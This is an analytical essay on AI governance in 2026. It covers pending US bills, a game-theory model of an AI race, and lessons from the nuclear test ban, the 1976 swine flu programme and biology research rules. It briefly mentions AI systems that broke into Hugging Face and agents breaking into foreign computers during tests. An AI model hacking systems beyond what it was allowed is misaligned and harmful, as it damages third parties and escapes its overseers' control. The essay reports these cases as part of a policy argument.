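The elections of 3 November 2026 were badly timed for passing a law. Public attention peaked in September, when members of Congress were about to leave to campaign. By the end of that month, Cruz and Klobuchar said there would be no committee action before the election, and Cruz complained that the parties still hadn't agreed on the text (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). Under Kingdon's account, either the lack of an agreed proposal or the bad timing could explain the inaction.

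Democrats won control of Congress and take over in January 2027. They will choose which bills get a hearing and can subpoena companies that have declined invitations, as Sam Altman did in September. They can't do much more alone, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes slowing AI down, takes two-thirds of both chambers. The result also doesn't show that people voted for AI regulation. In October few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI, although 67% disapproved of Trump's record on it.

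The proposals have changed more than the vote arithmetic. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills under consideration in early December, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Unlike earlier drafts, none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let them test models before internal use, which would cover systems like the ones that broke into Hugging Face. It would also let the regulator limit how fast a company's models improve.

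The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. The revised FRONTIER Act has lost its Republican co-author, at least for now. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, although the commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model. If METR is right about how fast Anthropic's models are improving, the companies will have trained several generations of models by the time the other measures take effect. Hashim and colleagues expect the AI industry's campaign spending in 2028 to far exceed what it spent in the midterms.

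Supporters of a costly law are in a better position than Kefauver was in early 1962, because they have drafts in both chambers and a worried public. They still lack the Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate and a president who would sign the law. A worse incident might change that, but Congress would then probably pass whichever draft was most readily available, so it matters a good deal whether that draft covers tests inside the companies.

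## Bringing rival states along

Congress can restrain American companies but not Chinese ones, so a senator who fully believes the warnings about AI may still vote against slowing down. If a Chinese company would build the same dangerous model a few months later, the US would lose out by holding back and still face most of the risk. Protecting the ozone layer was easier, because cutting CFCs was worth the cost to the US even if no other country did the same.

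### A model of the race

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out when pausing would be in a state's own interest. In their model, two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, are trying to build superintelligence, an AI far better than people at almost everything. Each decides once whether to race or pause. If a state races and wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built. Pausing removes that risk but makes the state less likely to win.

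A state scores 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely. W is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (it doesn't matter who wins) to 1 (the winner takes everything). If the winner loses control, both states score −K, where K is the harm from the catastrophe (C in the paper). If W and K are both 1, a state scores 1 for victory, 0 for defeat and −1 for catastrophe, so defeat is halfway between the other two.

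The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states, Δ, and on the technological uncertainty, σ. If both make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

which is 50% if there is no gap. A state that races against a pausing rival multiplies its odds of winning by e^B. Here B = (1 − s) ÷ σ, and s is the 85% chance that a racing winner stays in control. With σ at 0.1, B is 1.5 and the odds rise about 4.5-fold, so if only one of two equal states races, it wins 82% of the time.

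The table gives the average score of one of two equal states when the winner takes everything.

| Cost of catastrophe (K) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 |

The 0.57, for example, is the 82% chance of winning multiplied by 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.

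If K is 1, both states race, because racing scores better whether the rival pauses (0.57 rather than 0.50) or races (0.28 rather than 0.06). Each ends up with 0.28, although each would have had 0.50 if both had paused. If K is 10, both pause, because pausing scores better whatever the rival does. If K is 5, each state does best by doing what the other does, so they will pause only if each trusts the other to pause.

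In general, a state should pause if its rival pauses and

K ≥ W ÷ (1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1,

and it should pause even if its rival races when

K ≥ s × W ÷ (1 − s) × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1.

P is now the state's own chance of winning when both make the same choice. For the two equal states, these thresholds are 1.59 and 8.86. Roussel and colleagues call the region below the lower threshold "Preemption", the region between the two "Trust", and the region above the higher one "Safe Harmony".

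Their fourth situation, "Subversion", arises only when there is a gap between the states. Suppose that Δ is 0.2, so that the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and that K is 2. The frontrunner pauses whatever the laggard does. The laggard races, because this raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The laggard joins the pause only if K is above 3.56, but at that level neither state has to trust the other.

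### What the result depends on

The model's most important assumption is how it defines a "pause". A state that pauses stays in the contest, can still win, and is certain to keep control of its superintelligence if it does. Two equal states that both pause therefore each have a 50% chance of getting a safe superintelligence. Under a real moratorium, neither state could win while it lasted, and nobody can guarantee that the extra care would remove all the risk. The model describes two careful competitors better than it describes a halt, which makes stopping look more attractive than it would be.

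A smaller prize also lowers the thresholds. If W falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for two equal states fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If σ doubles to 0.2, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. A higher σ only makes speed less decisive. Roussel and colleagues interpret it as doubt that superintelligence is possible at all, but in their formulas somebody always wins.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much more pessimistic result. In that model, a catastrophe harms every player equally, so the harm cancels out when a player compares moving first with moving second, and players race even when catastrophe is probable. The two models seem to differ in whether a state's restraint lowers the risk or only changes who causes the disaster. Restraint lowers the risk if the careful state might still win, or if its example persuades the other to stop.

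Nobody has measured K for any government. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reasonably argues that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AIs, which puts K above zero but doesn't show how far above. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are coming to see K as higher, and cite open letters, opinion polls, President Biden's 2023 order on AI and the Bletchley summit. This is weak evidence, since President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. Two of the paper's seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

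Both states in the model face the same risk. The paper leaves differing beliefs to later work, but its formulas can be extended to cover them. Suppose two equal states agree that K is 10 and that racing brings the same gain in speed as before, but one puts the risk from racing at 15% and the other at 1%. Whatever the other does, the worried state pauses and the sceptical state races. The sceptical state then wins 82% of the time. By the worried state's estimate, pausing alone cuts the chance of catastrophe only from 15% to about 12%, while its chance of winning falls from 50% to 18%.

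If K is 5, even the worried state races. It would pause if its rival did, but it knows its rival won't. The sceptical state would join a pause only if it put the risk at 6.5% or more. If it put the risk at 0.12%, the figure the sceptics gave in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, it would join only if K were more than 300. Evidence that persuades both governments is therefore much more useful than evidence that further alarms one of them.

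### Fallout

The US and the Soviet Union were in a race of this kind when they began to discuss a ban on nuclear tests. In 1954 the US tested a hydrogen bomb, in a test named Bravo, that was about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb and roughly twice as powerful as its designers had expected. The fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to the death of one crew member. According to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), the US, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958.

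Experts disagreed about the danger to everyone else. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that the tests harmed people's health, though its own studies raised questions about strontium-90, a radioactive substance that gets into milk and from there into bones. Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb, thought the doses were fairly harmless. The chemist Linus Pauling organised a petition against testing, which more than 9,000 scientists signed. Any extra cancers would be hard to pick out among the millions that occur anyway, so neither side could prove its case by counting patients. In 2001, a government study tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. That suggests Pauling was right, but the study came four decades too late to inform decisions about testing.

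President Eisenhower was interested in a nuclear test ban partly because the tests made Americans look like "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers", as he told his advisers. The head of the Atomic Energy Commission and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviets. In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was stopping its tests on its own, which put pressure on Washington to respond. Eisenhower and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to ask scientists whether anyone could detect cheating on a ban.

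### Whether a test could be hidden

The scientists met in Geneva for seven weeks that summer. Tests in the air were easier to detect, since they scatter radioactive debris and make sound waves that travel a long way. Underground tests leave little evidence except a tremor. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the first movement on a seismograph can help tell them apart. But the Americans had data from only one deep underground test, of 1.7 kilotons.

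*Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) describes how the delegates agreed on the number of monitoring posts. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of one-kiloton underground tests would take about 650. The British delegate then outlined a system of about 170 posts that would work well down to five kilotons, and both sides accepted it. The head of the American delegation had tried to find out whether Washington would accept the tests this system would miss, but got no answer. The scientists thus made a political decision about how much cheating to tolerate.

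Their report said that each year between 20 and 100 earthquakes would look just like five-kiloton explosions, and that an international control body could send inspectors to the sites. The report left unclear who would staff the monitoring posts and how the control body would decide whether an inspection was necessary. The day after the conference ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend testing, and negotiations on a treaty opened on 31 October.

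In January 1959 the Americans told the Soviets that the report was too optimistic. Underground tests in Nevada the previous October had produced weaker signals than expected, and the number of suspicious earthquakes would be at least ten times higher. The Soviets refused to reopen the technical questions and accused the US of looking for an excuse to send in more inspectors. The American negotiator later wrote that the announcement "spread a pall over the negotiations".

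The Soviets were right to doubt the new figures. Burr and Montford report that the US Air Force had greatly overestimated how many small earthquakes occur in the Soviet Union, and that the secrecy of the work hid the mistake for years. According to Jacobson and Stein, American scientists had by 1962 reduced their estimate of unidentified Soviet tremors above a certain size from 60–100 a year to 10–15.

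Teller, who distrusted the Soviets and opposed a ban, had asked colleagues to look for ways to cheat on one. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, worked out that a bomb exploded in a big enough underground cavity would produce a seismic signal hundreds of times weaker. At a factor of 200, a 20-kiloton bomb would look like a 100-ton one. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had told the Geneva conference that this couldn't be done, quickly accepted the theory. A small test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 confirmed the effect, though the factor was only about 70. Digging such a cavity in secret would also have been a huge job. But Latter's theory had shifted the debate from what seismographs could detect to whether the Soviets could be trusted, which couldn't be settled with instruments.

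### The treaty that needed no inspectors

The informal halt lasted nearly three years. In September 1961 the Soviets resumed testing and the Americans soon followed. Together they tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

By then the negotiators were arguing about how many inspections each side could make a year. The US had started at around 20 and come down to seven, while the Soviets offered two or three. The gap was small, but each side cared about more than the number. Eisenhower had seen inspection partly as a way to open up Soviet society. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. Both leaders also had generals who wanted to keep testing.

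The US Joint Chiefs of Staff concluded in 1963 that the proposed comprehensive ban on nuclear tests was "not consistent with the national security". A senator who privately counted votes that May found at most 57 for it, ten short of the two-thirds needed. The same month, Senator Thomas Dodd, a critic of the comprehensive ban, proposed offering the Soviets a ban on tests that contaminated the air or the oceans, because the US could already detect those without inspectors. Thirty-three other senators joined him.

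Khrushchev, who had rejected this idea for years, accepted it that summer. Negotiators agreed the text in Moscow in July, and the three governments signed it on 5 August 1963. The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibits nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and underground explosions that spread debris beyond the testing country's borders. It did not create an inspection body. The US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

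After the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. France and China refused to sign and continued their atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980, and the treaty had no trade measures like the Montreal Protocol's to bring them in. Underground testing became routine and the arms race went on. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, since underground tests cost much more.

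Doubts about verification were an obstacle to the broader ban, but probably not the only one. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, recalled the military telling him that the Soviets could cheat by testing behind the moon (Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Kennedy's science adviser later wondered whether the Senate would have accepted a comprehensive treaty with *any* number of inspections. Monitoring was far better by the time governments signed one in 1996, but the Senate still voted it down in 1999, and the treaty has never come into force.

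The insistence on a broad ban also delayed a ban on atmospheric tests, which Eisenhower had offered in April 1959. If Khrushchev had accepted, the world might have avoided the fallout of 1961 and 1962. A narrow ban that each side can check for itself is usually better than a broad one that neither trusts, if the narrow one covers a harm that matters. The 1963 treaty met both conditions, because atmospheric tests spread radioactive debris that harmed people and also allowed other states to detect the tests. The treaty did much less to reduce the danger of nuclear war, because states could develop weapons just as well with underground tests.

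### What an AI agreement would have to check

AI has no close equivalent of fallout. Outsiders can see things like a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but they can't see what makes a model dangerous. The closest equivalent is perhaps an AI agent that breaks into computers abroad, since the victim can find traces of it. Two governments could agree to report such break-ins and to stop the tests that cause them. They wouldn't need to inspect each other's laboratories, though proving who was responsible for a break-in might be hard. The agreement would do little about a model that becomes dangerous before it leaves the company. To limit the development of AI itself, the governments would have to check at least four things.

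| To be checked | Possible evidence | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, spot checks | Smuggled chips, and those sold before the agreement |
| Data centres | Satellite images, power use, visits | Small sites, or a secret project inside an ordinary data centre |
| Training runs | Computer logs, meters on chips, repeating part of the training | Training disguised as work for customers |
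| Research | Publications, hiring, interviews, informers | An idea that a few people keep to themselves |

The evidence gets weaker from the top of the table to the bottom. Chips are objects that someone can count, and few companies can make the most advanced ones, but a better training method may fit on a page and so leave less evidence.

By a rough estimate, a hidden AI project could be quite small. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for more than 20 years, published a draft treaty in November 2025. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and monitor any group of more than 16 H100s, Nvidia's leading chip of 2023, or their equivalent. In practice, an H100 does perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ training calculations a second. Sixteen would need about five years to reach the limit, so ignoring groups that small seems safe.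 A thousand would need about a month, using about as much power as a thousand American homes. Satellites would have little chance of finding them, so inspectors would have to track the chips from the factory.

The limit would also have to fall over time. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take a tenth as many in a little over two years. An agreement that limited chips without slowing research would therefore weaken every year, and research is the hardest of the four to check.

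### The case for an international halt

MIRI makes the strongest case for stopping. The *Summary* of its report on AI governance compares four courses: an international halt, an American national project to build superintelligence first, leaving AI companies mostly alone, and mutual threats of sabotage. It concludes that only the halt avoids an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI believes an American victory would not help, because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence.

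Under the proposal, governments would first build an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere and check that they have stopped. They could then use it for a long halt, while less general AI for purposes such as medicine continued. MIRI proposes tracking chips and restricting their use, limiting the publication of methods that make training cheaper, and steering important researchers towards safer work. It thinks building this could take years, which is a good reason to start before anyone agrees that a halt is necessary.

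The best part of the plan is that it separates the switch, meaning the ability to order a halt, from the halt itself. A government that puts the risk at 1% might reject a halt and still pay for the switch. In the race model, the switch would help most in the "Trust" situation, where each state would stop if it could see that the other had stopped.

The political objection is that a halt would favour whoever cheats or stays out. Roussel and colleagues note that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, said the US would "hand an enormous advantage to China" if it stopped alone. That is a good argument against stopping alone, but MIRI wants a global halt that governments can enforce. *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, makes the more modest argument that the US has a security interest in AI safety in China even if it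 neither trusts China nor slows its own development.

Another objection is that the off switch could be dangerous, because whoever controls the world's advanced chips would have enormous power. MIRI concedes that any safe path gives fewer parties control over AI. It thinks the danger of tyranny would be fairly low if countries built the off switch together, and greater if one country took the lead and then halted everyone else. Beijing might also see foreign chip inspectors as spies, as Khrushchev saw foreign seismologists.

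The halt also has no clear end. MIRI would keep it until people understood AI well enough to solve the safety problems with confidence, but the experts who now disagree about the danger would presumably disagree about that too. In the view of some of them, the halt would keep blocking useful technology because of a tiny risk. MIRI thinks the present course will probably lead to extinction, and readers who don't will find the case for a long halt much weaker than the case for the switch.

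MIRI itself warns that chip tracking works only while few companies can make the chips. Governments that want the option of a halt could lose the best way to verify one if they wait.

### The diplomacy of 2026

At a summit in May 2026, Washington and Beijing agreed to resume talks on AI safety after a gap of about two years. On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The US kept its export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). This made a deal easier but excluded the part of AI development that is easiest to verify.

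When President Xi Jinping visited Washington a few days later, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical. The dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither text mentions any limits. Xi stressed that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity (*China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)).

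Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that leaders who endorse such talks will get "a channel rather than a process" unless both countries have agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow up. The AI talks of 2026 seem to have plenty of political guidance but too few technical experts, the reverse of the 1958 conference.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November, and accounts of what they agreed differ. Trump said some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while according to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve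 humans, Bessent says*). Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

If Bessent is right, the promise he describes goes further than the one Xi and President Biden made in 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but both governments put the 2024 promise in writing. Neither promise covers a company that loses control of a model during a test.

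Thorbecke (2026) reports in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing has dismissed some American warnings as "fearmongering" and sees the calls to slow down as an attempt to hold China back. Before the September talks, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster warned that they could become another way to contain China's technology (Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*). This suspicion is understandable when the US asks for cooperation on safety while refusing to sell China its best chips.

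Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). These risks may seem less pressing to them because Chinese companies are behind in AI. Eric Xu, a chairman of the technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up, which is how the laggard behaves in the "Subversion" situation.

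Other governments have tried to act without the two rivals. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

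Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on all countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). He cannot make any of them negotiate. The test ban took five years from the first conference, even though only three governments were at the centre of the talks.

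None of these steps legally binds a state or a company to limit AI. The dialogue commits the US and China only to talk, and the incident channel gives them a way to warn each other. Signatories of the Paris Call face no penalty for breaking their promises, and the Shenzhen understanding is too vague for anyone to say what would violate it.

A communication channel can still be useful even if neither side is obliged to use it. The US and the Soviet Union agreed to set up such a channel, their hotline, in June 1963, six weeks before they signed the limited test ban treaty. But they also had a draft of that treaty, which the West had proposed the previous August. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have offered the other a draft limit on AI.

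## Reviewing the measure and lifting it if the warning was wrong

A limit on AI would be easier to propose if everyone expected governments to lift it once it proved needless. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion a year for ten years and removes a fifth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss. If the government can't stop early, the measure is worth its cost only if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being true. If a review after one year will show whether the warning is true, and the government will lift the measure if it isn't, that threshold falls to about 0.5%. But if the government would lift a needless measure only half the time, the threshold is about 2.8%. Doubt that a temporary measure will be temporary is therefore a serious objection.

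Some past cases support them. In 2001 the US Congress set an expiry date for 16 of the surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Officials seldom want to admit that a measure they imposed was unnecessary. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may come to like it, because newcomers can't afford to. It is also hard to tell why a predicted harm never came. When the year 2000 began without the widely predicted computer failures, some people credited the repairs and others decided that the danger had been exaggerated. And some measures can't be undone, such as the invasion of Iraq, which later inquiries could only explain.

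### Swine flu, 1976

In January 1976 many recruits at Fort Dix, a New Jersey army base, caught respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. On 12 February the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that tracks epidemics, found that he and three others had caught swine flu. Experts believed that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans, and people under 50 had no antibodies to it. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a study that the next health secretary commissioned, reports that 13 men fell ill with swine flu and that blood tests suggested up to 500 had caught the virus. By March nobody had found it spreading between people anywhere else.

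CDC's director, David Sencer, called his advisory committee together on 10 March. Most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but didn't discuss these numbers. CDC's laboratory chief, Dowdle, recalled in *Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment* that none of them equated the virus with that of 1918. One member, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make the government store the vaccine instead of using it, but nobody answered him. Sencer's staff had already dismissed a stockpile, because a flu shot takes two weeks to work and air travellers could spread the virus across the country in that time.

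The only real deadline was for making the vaccine. Manufacturers grew it in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished that year's batch. If they slaughtered the roosters, as they normally did, they could not start again for months (Sencer and Millar (2006), in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*). In a memo to his superiors, Sencer nevertheless combined making the vaccine and giving it to all 213 million Americans into a single "go or no go" decision, due within two weeks. He called widespread swine flu a "strong possibility". When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked for the probability, an official told him it was unknown. The same day, Mathews wrote to the budget director that the virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976". President Ford announced the programme on 24 March, and Congress gave it $135 million.

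Trials showed that one dose of the vaccine didn't protect children. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, so Congress had to take on the liability. Vaccination finally began on 1 October, and within two weeks three elderly people in Pittsburgh died after getting their shots at the same clinic. The vaccine hadn't killed them, but nine states suspended vaccinations for a few days. More than 40 million people had still been vaccinated by mid-December.

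In late November doctors in Minnesota began to report vaccinated patients with Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis. Early data suggested that vaccination made the syndrome about 11 times as likely, with one case for every 105,000 people vaccinated and one death for every 2 million, or roughly 400 cases and 20 deaths in total. Later research supports these figures, and the Institute for Vaccine Safety's *Do Vaccines Cause Guillain-Barré Syndrome?* gives about one extra case per 100,000 vaccinations. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. By then the country had had one new case of swine flu, in Missouri, that nobody could trace directly to pigs.

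The swine flu warning was an unusually clear false alarm. The vaccine can't explain why the pandemic never came, because about four in five Americans and nearly everyone abroad were unvaccinated and didn't catch swine flu either.

The decision in March may still have been reasonable. The 1968 flu pandemic killed about 100,000 Americans. If vaccinating everyone would have halved the deaths in a similar pandemic, it would have saved 50,000 people, while the side effect would have killed about 100. Counting only deaths, mass vaccination was worthwhile if the chance of a pandemic was above 0.2%, and most of the committee's private estimates were at least ten times that. By October, however, the southern hemisphere had gone through a winter without an outbreak, so the chance must have been much lower. Nobody had decided how low it would have to be for the vaccine to stay in storage.

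### Splitting the decision

Neustadt and Fineberg listed seven faults in the programme. Specialists were overconfident in theories built on little evidence, several people had agendas of their own that swine flu happened to serve, and health officials were too eager to make politicians do the right thing. Officials also asked too few questions about the science and the practical problems, and gave little thought to the press or to CDC's reputation. The two faults that did most to prevent a reversal were that officials committed themselves to more than they had to decide and did not prepare to change their minds. Neustadt and Fineberg argued in their closing chapter, *Reflections*, that the government should have made the vaccine at once but waited for a trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size, before using it.

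On that plan, 1976 might have gone like this.

| When | Decision | Evidence needed to go ahead | What officials would have found |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Make the vaccine | Spread from person to person | Yes, at Fort Dix |
| June | Settle the doses | Results of trials | One dose was enough for adults but not for children |
| September | Vaccinate or store | A second outbreak of the agreed size, anywhere | None |
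| Monthly from October | The same | The same | A single case in Missouri, too small to count |

If the government had stockpiled the vaccine, it would still have spent most of the money, but it would have avoided the paralysis cases. Vaccination would have started later if the pandemic had come. Some state officials who doubted the threat told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of a new outbreak. Two months is a long time in a flu epidemic, and Sencer's worry about air travel was reasonable. Edwin Kilbourne, the most alarmed of the experts at the March meeting, still defended immediate vaccination decades later (Kilbourne, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*). Which plan was better depends on how quickly clinics could have vaccinated people from a stockpile, and nobody tried to find out.

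Sencer pointed out that officials did reconsider the programme three times, in June, July and December. Neustadt and Fineberg replied that nobody had written down the assumptions behind it, so Ford had nothing to compare the new facts with. As long as his advisers told him a pandemic was possible, but of "unknown" probability, he had no grounds to change course. Sencer and Donald Millar, who ran the programme, still thought in 2006 that it was better to overreact than to underreact when lives were at stake. But they conceded that a programme is harder to stop once a president has endorsed it.

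The programme damaged CDC's reputation. A television reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that CDC had been almost the last federal agency journalists trusted, and had now "lost its innocence". In 2009, during an actual swine flu pandemic, federal officials posted information about the events of 1976 while trying to reassure people that the new vaccine was safe, according to Relias Media's *Foul spirit of '76 haunts H1N1 response*. But Neustadt and Fineberg had no good information about what the general public thought, so the damage may have been mostly among journalists, doctors and politicians.

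The suspension needed a review too. The stored doses for the elderly combined swine flu vaccine with protection against that year's ordinary flu, which broke out in a Miami nursing home in January 1977. The outgoing officials had left the matter to the new health secretary, Joseph Califano. He added outsiders to the usual experts, had them meet in public and released the vaccine for people at high risk. It probably helped that he had not been responsible for starting or stopping the programme.

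### Recombinant DNA

Biologists handled a similar problem better. In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford was planning to join bacterial genes to a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. A colleague, Robert Pollack, objected that the work might put the virus's genes into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut (Fredrickson 1991, in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others asked scientists worldwide to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until someone had assessed the risks.

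About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to recommend replacing the pause with precautions matched to each experiment's "perceived hypothetical risk", in the words of the Congressional Research Service (1982). The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research, turned the recommendation into detailed rules in June 1976. The rules set four levels of laboratory security, required weakened bacteria for riskier work and prohibited a few experiments.

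In 1977 specialists concluded that the usual laboratory strain of bacteria was very unlikely to start an epidemic. NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice and found that they were far less infectious than the virus itself. The rules had delayed this experiment by requiring a maximum-security laboratory. Donald Fredrickson, who ran NIH at the time, wrote in his memoir that the Asilomar restrictions had "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks" (Fredrickson).

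NIH relaxed the rules substantially in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By 1982 few restrictions were left. The ethicist LeRoy Walters, who served on the committee that oversaw the rules, estimated in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the rules had delayed research by two or three years at most. He thought the main fault of the 1976 version was its lack of a clear procedure for revision, which made any proposal to relax it look like a violation.

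The graded levels probably made reversal much easier, because NIH could move one kind of experiment to a lower level without declaring the whole scheme a mistake. The scientists who had to follow the rules also had the skills and a strong incentive to produce evidence for loosening them.

Critics see the same arrangement as a conflict of interest. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff warned against letting NIH regulate research it also paid for, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Others object that the scientists chose a narrow question. *Asilomar Goes Underground* notes that the conference discussed how the research should proceed, not whether it should. In the early 1970s public debate had largely been about the ethics of altering human beings, but after Asilomar it turned to laboratory safety and who should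 regulate it (*Shifting Values and Shifting Risks*). *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* calls the technique's possible use in biological weapons one of the most significant issues the meeting neglected.

The critics are right about the narrowing, since a review of laboratory accidents could not settle whether people should redesign their children. But there is some evidence that scientists' control didn't distort the answer on safety. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a board of ordinary residents to investigate. After months of hearings, the board recommended letting the work continue under the NIH rules with a few extra safeguards.

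NIH never abolished its rules, and it did not propose replacing them until August 2026. The proposed policy would cover all biohazards and cut paperwork for low-risk research (NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026)).

### Research on dangerous pathogens

Reviews have done much less to settle a newer dispute in biology. In 2011 two laboratories revealed that they had altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters say such experiments help the world prepare for pandemics, while opponents fear they will cause one. In October 2014, after several accidents in federal laboratories, the White House paused funding for work that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause stopped 21 projects, and NIH later let ten resume. The government commissioned a long study of the risks and benefits, consulted its advisory board and, in December 2017, replaced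 the pause with case-by-case review.

The pause ended after a review, but the experts were as divided as before. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity expert, estimated that each year of such work in a laboratory had between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic. Ron Fouchier, who had led one of the ferret experiments, answered that his laboratory would cause one less than once in 33 billion years. They disagreed mainly about whether the accident record of other laboratories could be used to estimate the risk at his. No safe experiment could show who was right, whereas the mouse study had directly tested a fear about recombinant DNA.

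The dispute intensified again after COVID-19, whose origin is contested. The Biden administration wrote stricter rules, due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered an end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave officials 120 days to write a replacement policy (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). Officials missed the deadline (Reason, 2025), and the new policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

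The new US policy on high-risk pathogen research prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of experiment, such as making a pathogen spread more easily, if they could seriously harm society. An independent body must review borderline projects. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The article quotes Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, as saying that the policy could be too lax or too strict.

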